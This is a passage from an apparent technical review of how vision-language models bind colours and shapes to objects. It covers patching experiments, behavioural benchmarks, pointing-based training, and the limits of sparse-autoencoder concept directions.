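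Assouel, Campbell and colleagues tested whether better indices would reduce the errors. For each grid position, they averaged the last token's activations at layer 18 over images whose objects had different features. They then inserted the average for the missing object's position when the objects in an image shared features. This raised accuracy from 89% to 94% in a 3 × 3 grid and from 59% to 70% in a 4 × 4 grid. Accuracy on images whose objects had different features was 99% and 79% respectively, so inserting the averages closed about half of the gap.

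The later version replaced only the outputs of the location heads and had more varied results:

| model | different features | shared features | shared features, repaired | share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

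The paper concludes that weak indices cause the binding errors. The repair only partly supports this, because the inserted activations contain the location of the correct answer and so would help regardless of what had led the model to the wrong location. In most of the models, more than half of the gap also remained after the correct location was supplied. Either the inserted index was too weak to override the model's own, or some errors arise elsewhere, for example when the decoder reads the features.

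### What the encoder supplies and what the decoder computes

These experiments don't show where the index comes from, since a location in the decoder's keys could come from the encoder or from the order of the sequence. Cui and colleagues' strip replacements in rows of three coloured squares show that the encoder supplies a strong signal, much of it in background tokens. To isolate any signal from the decoder, they removed the encoder's by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. All three squares then carried the same location from the encoder, and only their places in the sequence differed.

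Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. Patching the squares' tokens alone could now switch the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. The decoder had evidently formed its own record of the order and stored it on the objects' tokens. Unlike the encoder's signal, this record was almost purely relative. The size of the drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a mixture of tokens from several images is an unusual input. With pictures of everyday objects, the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B fell to 19%, well below guessing, so the replacement must have done more than remove location.

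The encoder's signal appears at different stages in different models. Gemma 3 adds position embeddings to the patches at the input, and a probe could already decode a square's position from background tokens in the same column before the first attention layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder encodes position only through attention, and the same pattern took five to ten layers to form. Cui and colleagues suggest that the strips are a by-product of how each encoder represents rows and columns.

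The key swap changed only the objects' own tokens and nearly always worked, while replacing those tokens in Cui and colleagues' experiments did not reliably change the answer. These findings seem to conflict, but the interventions act at different points. The key swap changes the match in all the retrieval layers together, after the decoder has computed the relevant location. Replacing an object's tokens at one layer leaves the background intact, so later layers may still recover the original order from it. The questions also differed, with one asking for the colour of a named shape and the other for the colour to the left or right of something.

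The strips of image tokens in the objects' rows or columns don't contain all the location information either. Song and colleagues inserted image tokens from a scene in which two objects had swapped places. Averaged over layers, replacing all the image tokens changed the answer in 51 to 69% of cases, depending on the model, while replacing only the strips changed it in 5 to 34%. They also found a separate direction that encodes which object the question asks about and which one is the reference. To answer a question about left and right, the model needs this information as well as the two locations.

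How much the decoder contributes depends on the model. In Pixtral-12B, it seems to compute nearly all of the order itself. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens before they entered the decoder. The model could still name objects as well as before, but its success rate for drawing boxes around them fell from 35.3% to 1.9%. The shuffled tokens still contained whatever location information the encoder had given them, so the decoder must also rely on the order of the tokens.

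*Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a vision transformer that receives the question along with the image and locates the object within its own layers. The division of work between encoder and decoder therefore results from the usual design and isn't necessary.

### Amplifying location in photographs

Cui and colleagues used COCO photographs to test whether strengthening the encoder's location signal would correct mistakes. The models answered questions about whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. The researchers asked each question twice, with the order of the options swapped, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%. To strengthen the signal, they took the directions that their position probes had learned and added them to every image token, which doesn't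 require knowing where the objects are.

| accuracy | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged model | 53% | 60% |
| best strength for each question | 72% | 82% |
| best single strength, only errors retested | 65% | 77% |
| strength of 6, all questions retested | 54% | 71% |

With the best strength for each question, the change corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54% of Qwen's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. These figures are upper limits because the researchers chose each strength by its result. The third row is calculated as if answers that were already right stayed right, but many didn't. When the researchers retested every question, Gemma lost almost as many correct answers as it gained. The improvement in Qwen is more convincing, and the change lowered Qwen's scores by at most 5 points on seven tests unrelated to location.

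The name "amplification" may also be misleading. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every token, which leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so the benefit must come from how later layers process the shifted tokens. The questions were only about spatial relations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change helps a model match colours with objects.

### Objects that location can't separate

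A decoder can use location alone to retrieve an object's features only if nothing else is at that location. Where two objects overlap, one token may contain the colours of both, and attending to that token more precisely doesn't separate the colours.

An object inside another is harder still. Suppose a red ring surrounds a blue disc with the same centre. If ψ(*p*) is just the coordinates of a patch, the ring's patches and the disc's patches have the same average, so the two indices are identical and the decoder retrieves blue for both objects. A richer position code could give them different indices, since an average of many different vectors can preserve some information about the region it came from. The decoder would then need to use the index as a description of a region instead of a point.

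Large objects cause a different problem. A retrieval head that attends only to the middle of a large square can find its colour, but it can find the shape only if the encoder has copied that information there. If an object has differently coloured parts, the answer would depend on which part the head attended to.

Models have some information about an object's extent. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied randomly chosen tokens of an object into the area around it, the predicted boxes grew to match. The decoder can therefore treat a set of similar tokens as one region. But similarity alone would not separate two touching dogs, unless their tokens also contained something like the same-object signal. A spatial index for large or crowded objects therefore depends on patch grouping.

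One could test the index with the ring and the disc by measuring the average difference between their keys over many colours, applying the swap, and asking the model for the ring's colour. If the model normally answers correctly but the swap changes its answer to the disc's colour, the index must contain more than the location of the centre.

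## Failures on multi-object tasks and where they arise

Many widely used vision-language models are closed, so outside researchers can test them only through their answers. A model that calls a red square blue may have paired the features wrongly, but it may also have misidentified the colour, selected the wrong object or guessed. A behavioural test has to distinguish these possibilities before the model's errors count as evidence about binding.

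### Controls for a binding test

A binding test should use the same features in every answer option. If an image shows a red tin and a blue bottle, a model can reject "a green tin and a blue bottle" because nothing in the image is green. To reject "a blue tin and a red bottle", it has to know which color belongs to which object.

In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) compared these two kinds of change in 80 detailed synthetic scenes. They tested 22 models that, like CLIP, compare one vector for the image with one for the caption. To pass, a model had to give both correct image-caption pairs a higher similarity than both wrong pairs. If the four scores were in random order, a model would pass one time in six (16.7%). When one object changed colour, the models passed 17.2 to 52.4% of the time. When two objects swapped colours, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8% of the time.

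Delisle and Perona conclude from the scores below 16.7% that the models systematically favour the wrong pairing. That doesn't follow, as these invented similarities show:

| | original image | edited image |
|---|---|---|
| original caption | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| edited caption | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The correct pairs add up to 0.60, slightly more than the wrong pairs' 0.58, but this model still fails because the original caption scores higher with both images. A model that ignored word order would give both captions the same score and would never pass. A model with little or no information about the pairing should therefore score near zero on the test.

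A test also has to show that the model recognises the features when there is nothing to confuse them with. *Auto-Comp* (2026) does this with single-object versions of its tasks, and the best models scored high on them.

Models can guess correctly more often than the number of options would predict. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) replaced the images in a three-option test with plain grey ones. Six models still scored 66 to 95% on 500 questions about how a part relates to a whole, because wrong options such as "the pants are wearing the man" can be rejected without an image. The order of the options also affects accuracy. In Delisle and Perona's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right image 76.5% of the time when that image came first and 30.0% when it came second.

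Finally, tests have to vary the overlap between objects separately from their number, because crowding causes errors by itself. Chodavarapu asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether a colour was present among flat shapes, which requires no binding, and the model's error rate rose from 6% with one shape to 42% with five.

### Search, counting and description in 2024

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) combined several of these ideas in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which newer models have since replaced.

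Their search task followed Treisman and Gelade's, with 4 to 50 distractors (objects other than the target). In the easy condition, the model had to detect a green circle among red ones. In the hard condition, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so only the combination of colour and shape set it apart. Another version used rendered spheres and cubes. Half of the images contained a target, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. All four models were always right in the easy condition, with any number of distractors. In the hard condition, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

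The hard condition, unlike the easy one, also requires the model to tell an L from a T. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) used a search task that helps separate this demand from binding. The model had to say which quarter of the image contained a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, all at random angles. When the target had its own colour, GPT-4o scored 85% regardless of the number of distractors. When only the combination of colour and digit identified the target, accuracy fell as distractors were added (*r* = −0.244). But it fell about as much when all the digits were the same colour (*r* = −0.267), so that the model did not need to pair colour with digit. Some of the decline in such tasks may therefore come from difficulty telling similar shapes apart. Campbell and colleagues' spheres and cubes are easier to distinguish, so that version is better evidence about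 binding.

In the counting task, images contained 1 to 20 objects. The models were accurate up to about five objects and much worse from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects that share features. However, swapping features between identical objects doesn't change the scene, so the errors on those images can't be mispairings of colour and shape. These errors suggest that the models fail to keep the objects apart, which is closer to a failure of patch grouping than of feature binding.

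The scene description task is the most direct test of the four. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 rendered ones. For each scene, Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. If no two objects in a scene are identical, the number of triplets is

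Σᵢ (other objects with the colour of *i*) × (other objects with the shape of *i*).

Campbell and colleagues found that errors increased with the number of triplets as well as with the number of objects. A scene of twelve objects has no triplets if the objects have no features in common, but 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 if they are the twelve combinations of three colours and four shapes. If the only limit were on the number of objects, we would expect the same number of errors in both scenes.

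Poor perception of individual features doesn't explain this pattern well either. A model that perceives colours poorly should misread them whether or not another object has the same colour. Guessing should even become easier in scenes with many triplets, because these have fewer colours to choose from. Binding errors, by contrast, require objects whose features the model can confuse, and shared features make it harder to single out the right object. Shared features also weaken the spatial index in language decoders, as the previous section described.

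A breakdown of the errors would strengthen the evidence. Campbell and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one, which doesn't distinguish listing a yellow X that isn't there from leaving out an object that is. A model that has to write "green" five times may simply lose track of which green objects it has already listed. The triplet count also ignores whether the fourth combination, here the yellow X, is already in the scene. If it is, swapping the two shapes' colours produces no new object, so a better predictor would count only triplets whose fourth combination is missing.

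### Splitting an image into parts

In their last task, Campbell and colleagues showed a pair of objects and asked which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as the same shape but different colours. The three pairs appeared either in one image or in three separate images. The table gives accuracy for listing all the features, naming the relations within a pair and choosing the matching pair, first with one image and then with separate images.

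| model | features | relations | matching pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85% → 100% | 80% → 91% | 91% → 99% |
| GPT-4o | 97% → 100% | 88% → 98% | 99% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% → 100% | 92% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 100% → 100% | 84% → 89% | 56% → 60% |

GPT-4V's results fit a binding problem, since it made mistakes about features when they appeared in a single image but none when they appeared in separate images. Gemini's results do not fit, because it listed every feature in a single image correctly but scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when it had to choose the matching pair. It must have had trouble comparing the relations or following the task.

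Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We from Intelligent Visual Deductive Reasoning?*, found a similar effect with Raven's matrices, intelligence-test puzzles in which one pattern is missing from a grid. When they asked GPT-4V to describe each pattern, it sometimes produced what they called "Chimera descriptions", which combined parts of neighbouring patterns. In one puzzle, it reported a triangle with an X inside, apparently taking the X from the pattern next to the triangle. When they also gave the model each pattern as a separate image, it described the patterns more accurately, and its accuracy on 60 generated puzzles rose from 7.4% to 21.2%.

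The improved descriptions are better evidence about binding than the puzzle scores. Guessing is right about 12% of the time on these puzzles, so the model was still solving few of them. Zhang and colleagues also found errors with a different source. After GPT-4V wrongly described some dots as a line, it repeated the mistake for later patterns, which suggests it was continuing its own text instead of using the image. Separate images could reduce both kinds of error, and may also give the model more detail about each pattern.

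### Results for newer models

The newest detailed results come from *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026). They collected 524 images, mostly photographs, containing groups of three to six objects of the same class, such as cars or cups, and asked 9,580 questions about colour and position. One question might be "What color is the leftmost car?" They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched another object in the group, and as a different kind of error if it matched none. They also cropped the image around the object they had asked about and asked for its colour again. The last two columns below cover only the questions used for this comparison.

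| model | correct | misbinding, all questions | misbinding, full image | misbinding, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
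| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% | 15.2% |

Cropping more than halved the misbinding rate of LLaVA-1.5, so the other objects had evidently been interfering. It did not lower the rate for Qwen3-VL-Plus or Gemini-3.5-Flash. About one answer in ten still matched another object's colour, even though a crop contains at most small parts of the neighbouring objects. Many of these answers may be ordinary mistakes in naming colours. If a model calls a dark blue car black and a black car is beside it, the answer counts as misbinding. Cropping could also have caused new errors that replaced the ones it removed, so the true rate of binding errors in these two models remains uncertain.

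Wrong answers to the questions about position may also come from miscounting. A model that describes the second car instead of the third may have bound every colour correctly. Xu and colleagues report that about 81% of misbindings came from an adjacent object, which they interpret as competition between neighbours. But most groups have only three objects. In a group of *n*, a wrong object chosen at random would be adjacent in 2/*n* of cases, which averages about 60% over the dataset. Miscounting by one would also favour neighbours, as would repeating the colour in a question such as "What color is the car to the right of the red car?", where the red car is adjacent to the right answer.

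In Delisle and Perona's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 42.5% of 200 sampled image pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 12.0%. These models made four separate choices for each pair instead of producing four similarity scores. Four independent guesses would all be right 6.25% of the time, so even the two lower scores may be better than guessing. The sample covered all 16 kinds of edit, including changes of pose and number, so these figures do not measure colour binding alone.

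*Auto-Comp* found that, with only two objects, instruction-tuned text-generating models were more than 88% accurate when the wrong option swapped the objects' features. Smaller open models remain weak in more natural scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B scored 40 to 51% on Chodavarapu's three-option questions about the relative positions of two objects, only 5 to 10 points higher than when they were given the grey image instead of the real one.

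None of these studies tested the strongest models available in October 2026, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the triplet task on models from that year. The 2024 scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often current models make binding errors.

### Pointing to one object at a time

People avoid illusory conjunctions by attending to objects one after another. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar strategy helps a vision-language model. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, before answering, and a second copy to give only the final answer.

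For visual search, they trained both versions on 2,000 scenes of 50 letters, with at most one target in each. The test scenes used targets with new combinations of colour and letter. Both versions were almost always right when there was one target, but only the pointing version remained accurate when there were more. Extra targets should make the task easier, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut that depended on there being just one. (They also make the task easier for the pointing version, which stops as soon as it finds a target.)

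In a harder test, both versions trained on counting up to 10 objects and then had to count 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing version still did well, even when the test scenes were more varied or less varied than the training scenes. With photographs, pointing also helped on larger numbers, but both versions struggled even with the numbers they had trained on.

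The pointing version had two advantages besides coordinates. It wrote more text before answering, which allows more computation, and its training examples listed every object's features. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested these explanations with further versions for the counting task:

- one wrote only a row of dots before answering
- one listed every object's shape and colour but wrote dots in place of the coordinates
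- one gave the shape and colour first and the coordinates afterwards
- one gave the coordinates first but took the objects in random order

The original order, with coordinates immediately before each description, worked best. This fits the idea that the coordinates direct the model to an object before it reads the object's features. Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed similar trends.

To see whether the model also searched internally, they examined Molmo-7B, an open model already trained to point. As it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention focused on the corresponding object, most precisely in layer 19, though nobody had trained the attention to do this. They then replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another. In layer 19, this made the model much more likely to write the other object's coordinates. A small group of attention heads, which they call search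 heads, accounted for much of the effect.

The same replacements showed the order of the search. Suppose the model normally goes through objects 1 to 6. If it received the attention pattern for object 5 while it was pointing to object 2, it continued with object 6 and skipped the ones between. If it received the pattern for object 2 while pointing to object 5, it went on to object 5 and the objects after it instead of starting again from object 3. The model therefore keeps some record of how far it has got, as well as where it is attending now.

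Haputhanthri and colleagues found search heads in Qwen2.5-VL too. Preventing a few of these heads from attending to the image lowered accuracy sharply, while doing the same to random heads had little effect. This is good evidence that pointing relies on an internal search. The original Qwen2.5-VL already showed a weaker form of this search when asked to point, at least on the objects it described correctly, so the training did not create it from nothing.

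Haputhanthri and colleagues also measured attention during search in scenes with one target, distractors that shared its colour or letter, and distractors that shared neither. The original Qwen2.5-VL attended more to the distractors that shared a feature, and training it to point reduced this. They conclude that overlapping representations cause binding errors. The attention pattern supports this, but some attention to similar objects would be useful in any search, and they did not show that the model failed on the scenes where its attention was most misdirected.

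### Resolution, training data and language priors

A model may fail on small objects because the patches don't contain enough detail to recognise them. Cropping and splitting can't rule this out, because they often enlarge the object as well as removing its neighbours. A better control would cover the other objects with grey and leave the target at its original size. If that corrects the answer, the problem was interference, not resolution. The triplet task also controls for resolution, because the number of features that objects share can vary without changing their size.

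Training data can be the reason a model fails to bind, so the two explanations do not always compete. Training can also teach a narrow skill that only looks like binding. Chodavarapu trained three models on questions whose wrong options differed from the right one in a single detail. On a separate test of spatial relations, LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved from 62.8% to 85.9%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B gained only 3.2 and 6.0 points. LLaVA-NeXT reached just 66.1% when trained only on the other kinds of question, so most of its gain depended on practice with spatial questions. *Auto-Comp* similarly reports that training with exchanged features helped on its exchange task but only marginally on a second task designed to cause confusion.

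Some gains do extend beyond the training examples. Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour, using scenes with up to 49 distractors. Training on a hundred examples substantially improved its accuracy, including in scenes with 50 to 99 distractors, although accuracy still fell as the number of distractors grew.

Language priors bias answers towards familiar combinations, so a model may call a banana yellow whatever its colour in the image. Pairing colours and shapes arbitrarily removes most of this influence, which is one reason to trust the triplet task more than questions about photographs. Testing the model on grey images can then detect any influence that remains.

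### Three places where the pairing can fail

Even a clear binding error doesn't show which part of the system caused it. The vision encoder may have lost the pairing between features and objects. The pairing may also have been lost later, when the model averaged the patch tokens or compressed them into fewer vectors. Or it may have reached the component that uses the image representation, such as a language decoder or CLIP's comparison with a caption, and that component failed to use it. Researchers could identify each case by a different observation, provided that they test the same model on the images it gets wrong.

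| place of failure | observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| encoder | no suitable probe recovers the pairing from the patch tokens, even when it can select an object's tokens |
| summary step | a probe recovers the pairing from the patch tokens but not from the summary |
| reader | a probe recovers the pairing from the vectors that the reader receives, and changing only the reader corrects the answer |

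As with the probes discussed earlier, a probe here can succeed using feature counts alone, without information about which features belong to the same object. If it fails, a better probe might still find that information.

There is good evidence for failures at the last two places, the summary step and the reader. Huang and colleagues found a gap between DINOv2's patch tokens and its summary vector, which points to the summary step. CLIP's matching errors with two objects point to the reader, as do the decoder errors that a better location index corrected. Clear cases of the encoder losing the pairing are harder to find. They seem most likely where objects overlap or several fit inside one patch, but few of the probing studies have tested these conditions.

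The behavioural results are less specific about where the failures arise. Splitting an image changes what the encoder processes and leaves the decoder with fewer objects to search, so GPT-4V's gains could come from either change. The gains from pointing are ambiguous too, because Haputhanthri and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, which may have changed the encoder as well. Repeating the training with the encoder frozen would settle this. If pointing still helped as much, the tokens must already have contained the pairing.

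For an open model, researchers could also compare two changes on each image that produces a wrong answer. The first restricts the decoder's attention to the target's tokens after the encoder has processed the full image. The second covers the other objects before encoding. If the first change corrects the answer, the decoder had been attending to the wrong tokens. If only the second does, the encoder had probably already mixed the target's features with those of its neighbours.

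## What a concept direction can say about one object among several

A concept direction is a vector *v* that researchers take to stand for one visual concept, such as red. To measure how much red an activation vector *x* contains, they compute the dot product *v*·*x*. This practice assumes that the network stores features as a weighted sum,

*x* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*. As Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) explain in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, the dot product *v*ᵢ·*x* is then close to *a*ᵢ, provided that the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are present at once.

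A linear probe trained on labelled images gives the direction for one known concept. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions without labels. It computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*,

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each number in *z* is the activation of one dictionary entry, and the matching column of *W*_d is that entry's direction. In the basic version, training minimises |*x* − *x̂*|² + λΣₖ*z*ₖ, which rewards an accurate reconstruction from few active entries. Researchers usually name an entry after the images or patches that activate it most.

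The dictionaries are large. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained one with 24,576 entries for the smallest of three CLIP models, whose patch tokens have 768 numbers each. On average, 30 entries were active per token. They sampled four tokens from each image, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes training on randomly sampled tokens. The same-object signal is a relation between tokens, but the loss never compares two patches of the same image, so it doesn't reward the autoencoder for finding that signal.

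### Three readings of one scene

If the summary vector is a sum of feature directions, the scene with a red square and a blue circle gets the same scores as the scene with the colours exchanged. High scores for "red" and "square" therefore mean only that both occur somewhere in the image. Wattenberg and Viégas described this problem early on for interpretability research. The sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector shows that both animals are in the scene, but not which one is perched on the other.

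On patch tokens, the same two directions each give a score at every patch, which produces one map for red and one for square. The two maps are high in the same place in the first scene and in different places in the second. Their overlap can be measured simply as Σₚ red(*p*) × square(*p*), which is 1 for the first scene and 0 for the second if each object fills one patch. The pairing comes from this product, which the person comparing the maps has to compute.

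A dictionary entry for "red square" would represent the pairing directly, but every combination needs its own entry. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that binding features by multiplying them could turn a network's *m* feature directions into *m*² directions for pairs. Pairing 157 attributes with 157 kinds of object would fill a dictionary of 24,576 entries. Rare combinations also need a lot of training data. If one image in 10,000 has a teapot and one teapot in 100 is purple, only one image in a million has a purple teapot.

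An entry can also be labelled "red square" without representing the pairing. Let *r* and *s* be perpendicular directions of length 1 for red and square. Two separate entries reconstruct *r* + *s* with activations of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. One merged entry with the direction (*r* + *s*)/√2 reconstructs the same sum with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours merging features that often occur together. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this merging among the known failures of the method.

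On patch tokens, a threshold on the merged direction can still separate the scenes, because a red square's token scores 1.41 and a red circle's token scores 0.71. On a summary vector that only adds up features, both scenes score 1.41, so no threshold can separate them. The entry would be active for a blue square beside a red circle, but its strongest images would not reveal this if they all showed a single red square.

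### When overlapping maps mislead

Where a red square touches a blue circle, a patch on the border contains both colours, a straight edge and a curve. All four maps can be high there, so the overlap supports "red circle" as much as "red square". Small objects are most prone to this ambiguity because a larger share of their patches lie on the outline. A square object 4 patches wide has 12 of its 16 patches on its outline, compared with 36 of 100 for one 10 patches wide.

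Occlusion causes a similar error. If a red post stands in front of a blue car, the tokens for the post may represent "car" as well as "red", because the patches around them show a car.

The maps can also miss a correct pairing. A car's door shows its colour, while its wheels and lights identify it as a car. If the door's token represents red but not "car", and the wheel's token represents "car" but not red, the "red" and "car" maps don't overlap on a red car. Another known failure of sparse autoencoders can have the same effect. A general entry for red may stay inactive on red apples because a specialised entry activates instead, so the apples are missing from the red map.

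Attention adds to these problems by moving information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained autoencoders on the patch tokens of a large CLIP model and traced each activation back to the parts of the image that caused it. One entry, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the image caused the activation. The entry was active only when the image also contained a frowning face, so it represented a combination of separate things in the scene.

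To check the tracing, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches from the original image one at a time. The entry's activation recovered faster when they added patches in order of traced importance than in order of activation. They also inspected the first 100 entries at each layer by hand. Entries whose strongest patches did not match their evidence were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14% at layer 22. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and they did not test whether the maps pair features correctly.

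Ro and colleagues measured how consistently each entry's map stays on the same part of an image. They cropped each image twice, shifting the crop by one patch, and compared the entry's two maps over the shared area, where the pixels were identical and only their surroundings and positions in the grid had changed. Most entries stayed in place, but a sizeable minority, which they call global, moved unpredictably. They then removed each group from the tokens and trained linear classifiers to segment ADE20K photographs.

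| CLIP model | global entries | segmentation, unchanged | without global entries | without local entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 29% | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| large | 15% | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| large, 336 pixels | 32% | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

The local entries evidently contain most of what segmentation needs, which supports reading them as maps. They are also far more numerous, so removing them takes away more of each token, which may account for part of the larger drop. For a global entry, where the map is high is weak evidence of which object the entry describes. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) notes that an entry learned from the [CLS] token has no map.

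### Tests with several objects

Klotz and colleagues come closest to a direct test of the pairing. They made pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute or object, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped, and used them to study autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. For each attribute, they built a small group of entries by picking the entry that best predicted the attribute, setting aside the images it accounted for, and repeating this until the prediction stopped improving. The group counts as active if any of its entries is active. The "striped" group should become active when stripes are added and inactive when they are removed.

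Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. A dictionary with an entry for every combination would have to be large, so it may also respond less reliably.

Their score measures whether attributes are present in the scene, not which object has them. If two objects swap colours, the list of attributes stays the same, so no group should switch on or off, and an autoencoder that had lost track of which colour belonged to which object would still respond correctly. The score can stay at zero even after a real change, such as a blue car turning red beside another red car, because the "red" group was already active. Klotz and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark by Fel and colleagues that combines several objects in a collage, but it checks only whether each class has an entry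 that activates when the class is present.

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) examined pairing in CLIP without a sparse autoencoder. They gave CLIP an image with a red square and a green circle and used gradients to map which regions raised the image's similarity to a caption. For "a green circle", the map highlighted the circle. For "a green square", which was not in the image, it highlighted both objects. One would expect this if colour and shape contribute separately, but it is a single example.

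They also looked for a cause in 24,576 of CLIP's neurons, using 500 images of simple shapes. Many selective neurons responded to several features, such as squares, circles and pink. They gave each pair of features a "superposition" score, meant to show how far the two share neurons. Pairs with higher scores lay closer together in CLIP's output and were more often confused. They describe the correlation as weak. The score also doesn't measure sharing, because it adds each neuron's preference for one feature to its preference for the other. One neuron for red and one for square therefore score the same as two neurons that each respond equally to both. They counted confusions between features, not features attached to the wrong object.

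No published study seems to have tested a vision sparse autoencoder on scenes that contain the same features in different pairings. The errors at borders and behind posts are therefore inferred from how tokens mix information, and nobody has measured how often they occur.

### Edits that miss their object

Researchers also use concept directions to change what a network represents. Suppose an image has a red square and a red circle, and we want to turn the square blue. Adding *v*_blue − *v*_red to the summary vector gives a vector with one part each of red, blue, square and circle. This fits a blue square with a red circle and a red square with a blue circle equally well. Making the edit stronger or weaker doesn't help, because neither direction is tied to a particular object.

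Replacing a whole-object vector for "red square" with one for "blue square" specifies which object to change. In experiments by Uselis and colleagues, such replacements usually produced a vector that matched the intended scene, at least when the two objects in the original scene had no feature in common.

One can add the blue direction only to the patch tokens that cover the square. This works as long as later layers take the square's colour from those tokens. Lepori and colleagues successfully exchanged colours in early layers, which shows that such an edit can work. By a later layer, attention may have copied the original red to background tokens, [CLS] or the words of a question, and the edit would not change those copies.

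Ro and colleagues' results suggest that copies could remain in outlier tokens. Vision transformers often have a few of these tokens, usually in plain background areas. They have very large activations and collect information about the whole image. In the base CLIP model, the combined activation of the global entries averaged 83.5 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on the rest. An edit limited to one object would miss most of this activity, though it is unknown whether the activity includes information about the colours of individual objects.

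Copying can also make it harder to find the right direction. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a layer that adds a transformed copy of one token to another:

*t*′ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + *At*ⱼ.

Applied to images, Wattenberg and Viégas's argument would give red two directions, *v*_red for a patch's own colour and *Av*_red for the colour of the other patch. They call such duplicates echo features. A probe might learn *Av*_red because it predicts the label well, even though the network's output depends mainly on *v*_red. Subtracting the probe's direction would then change the output little. An echo feature could also produce high values in the red map on a patch beside the red object. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and their example concerns toxic text.

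Adding several directions can activate entries that nobody intended to change. Suppose an unrelated entry has a dot product of 0.3 with both "blue" and "square" and becomes active above 0.5. Adding either direction alone leaves it off, but adding both brings it to 0.6 and activates it. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) analyses how this interference grows as more directions are combined. The analysis is mostly theoretical and does not test which object receives which feature.

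### Bound objects as directions

All of this leaves concept directions valid for detecting whether a feature is present. A defender can go further and argue that bound objects are directions too. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a code in which two fixed matrices *A* and *B* act as slots:

*x* = *A*(red + square) + *B*(blue + circle).

If *A* and *B* are random rotations, the directions *A*·red and *B*·red are nearly perpendicular. A dot product with *A*·red then gives about 1 for this scene and about 0 when the colours are swapped. Every feature is still a direction, and a sparse autoencoder could find them all. But its dictionary would have two entries for red without showing that one of them belongs with *A*·square. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest recovering the slots by looking for a single linear transformation that maps many entries onto their duplicates.

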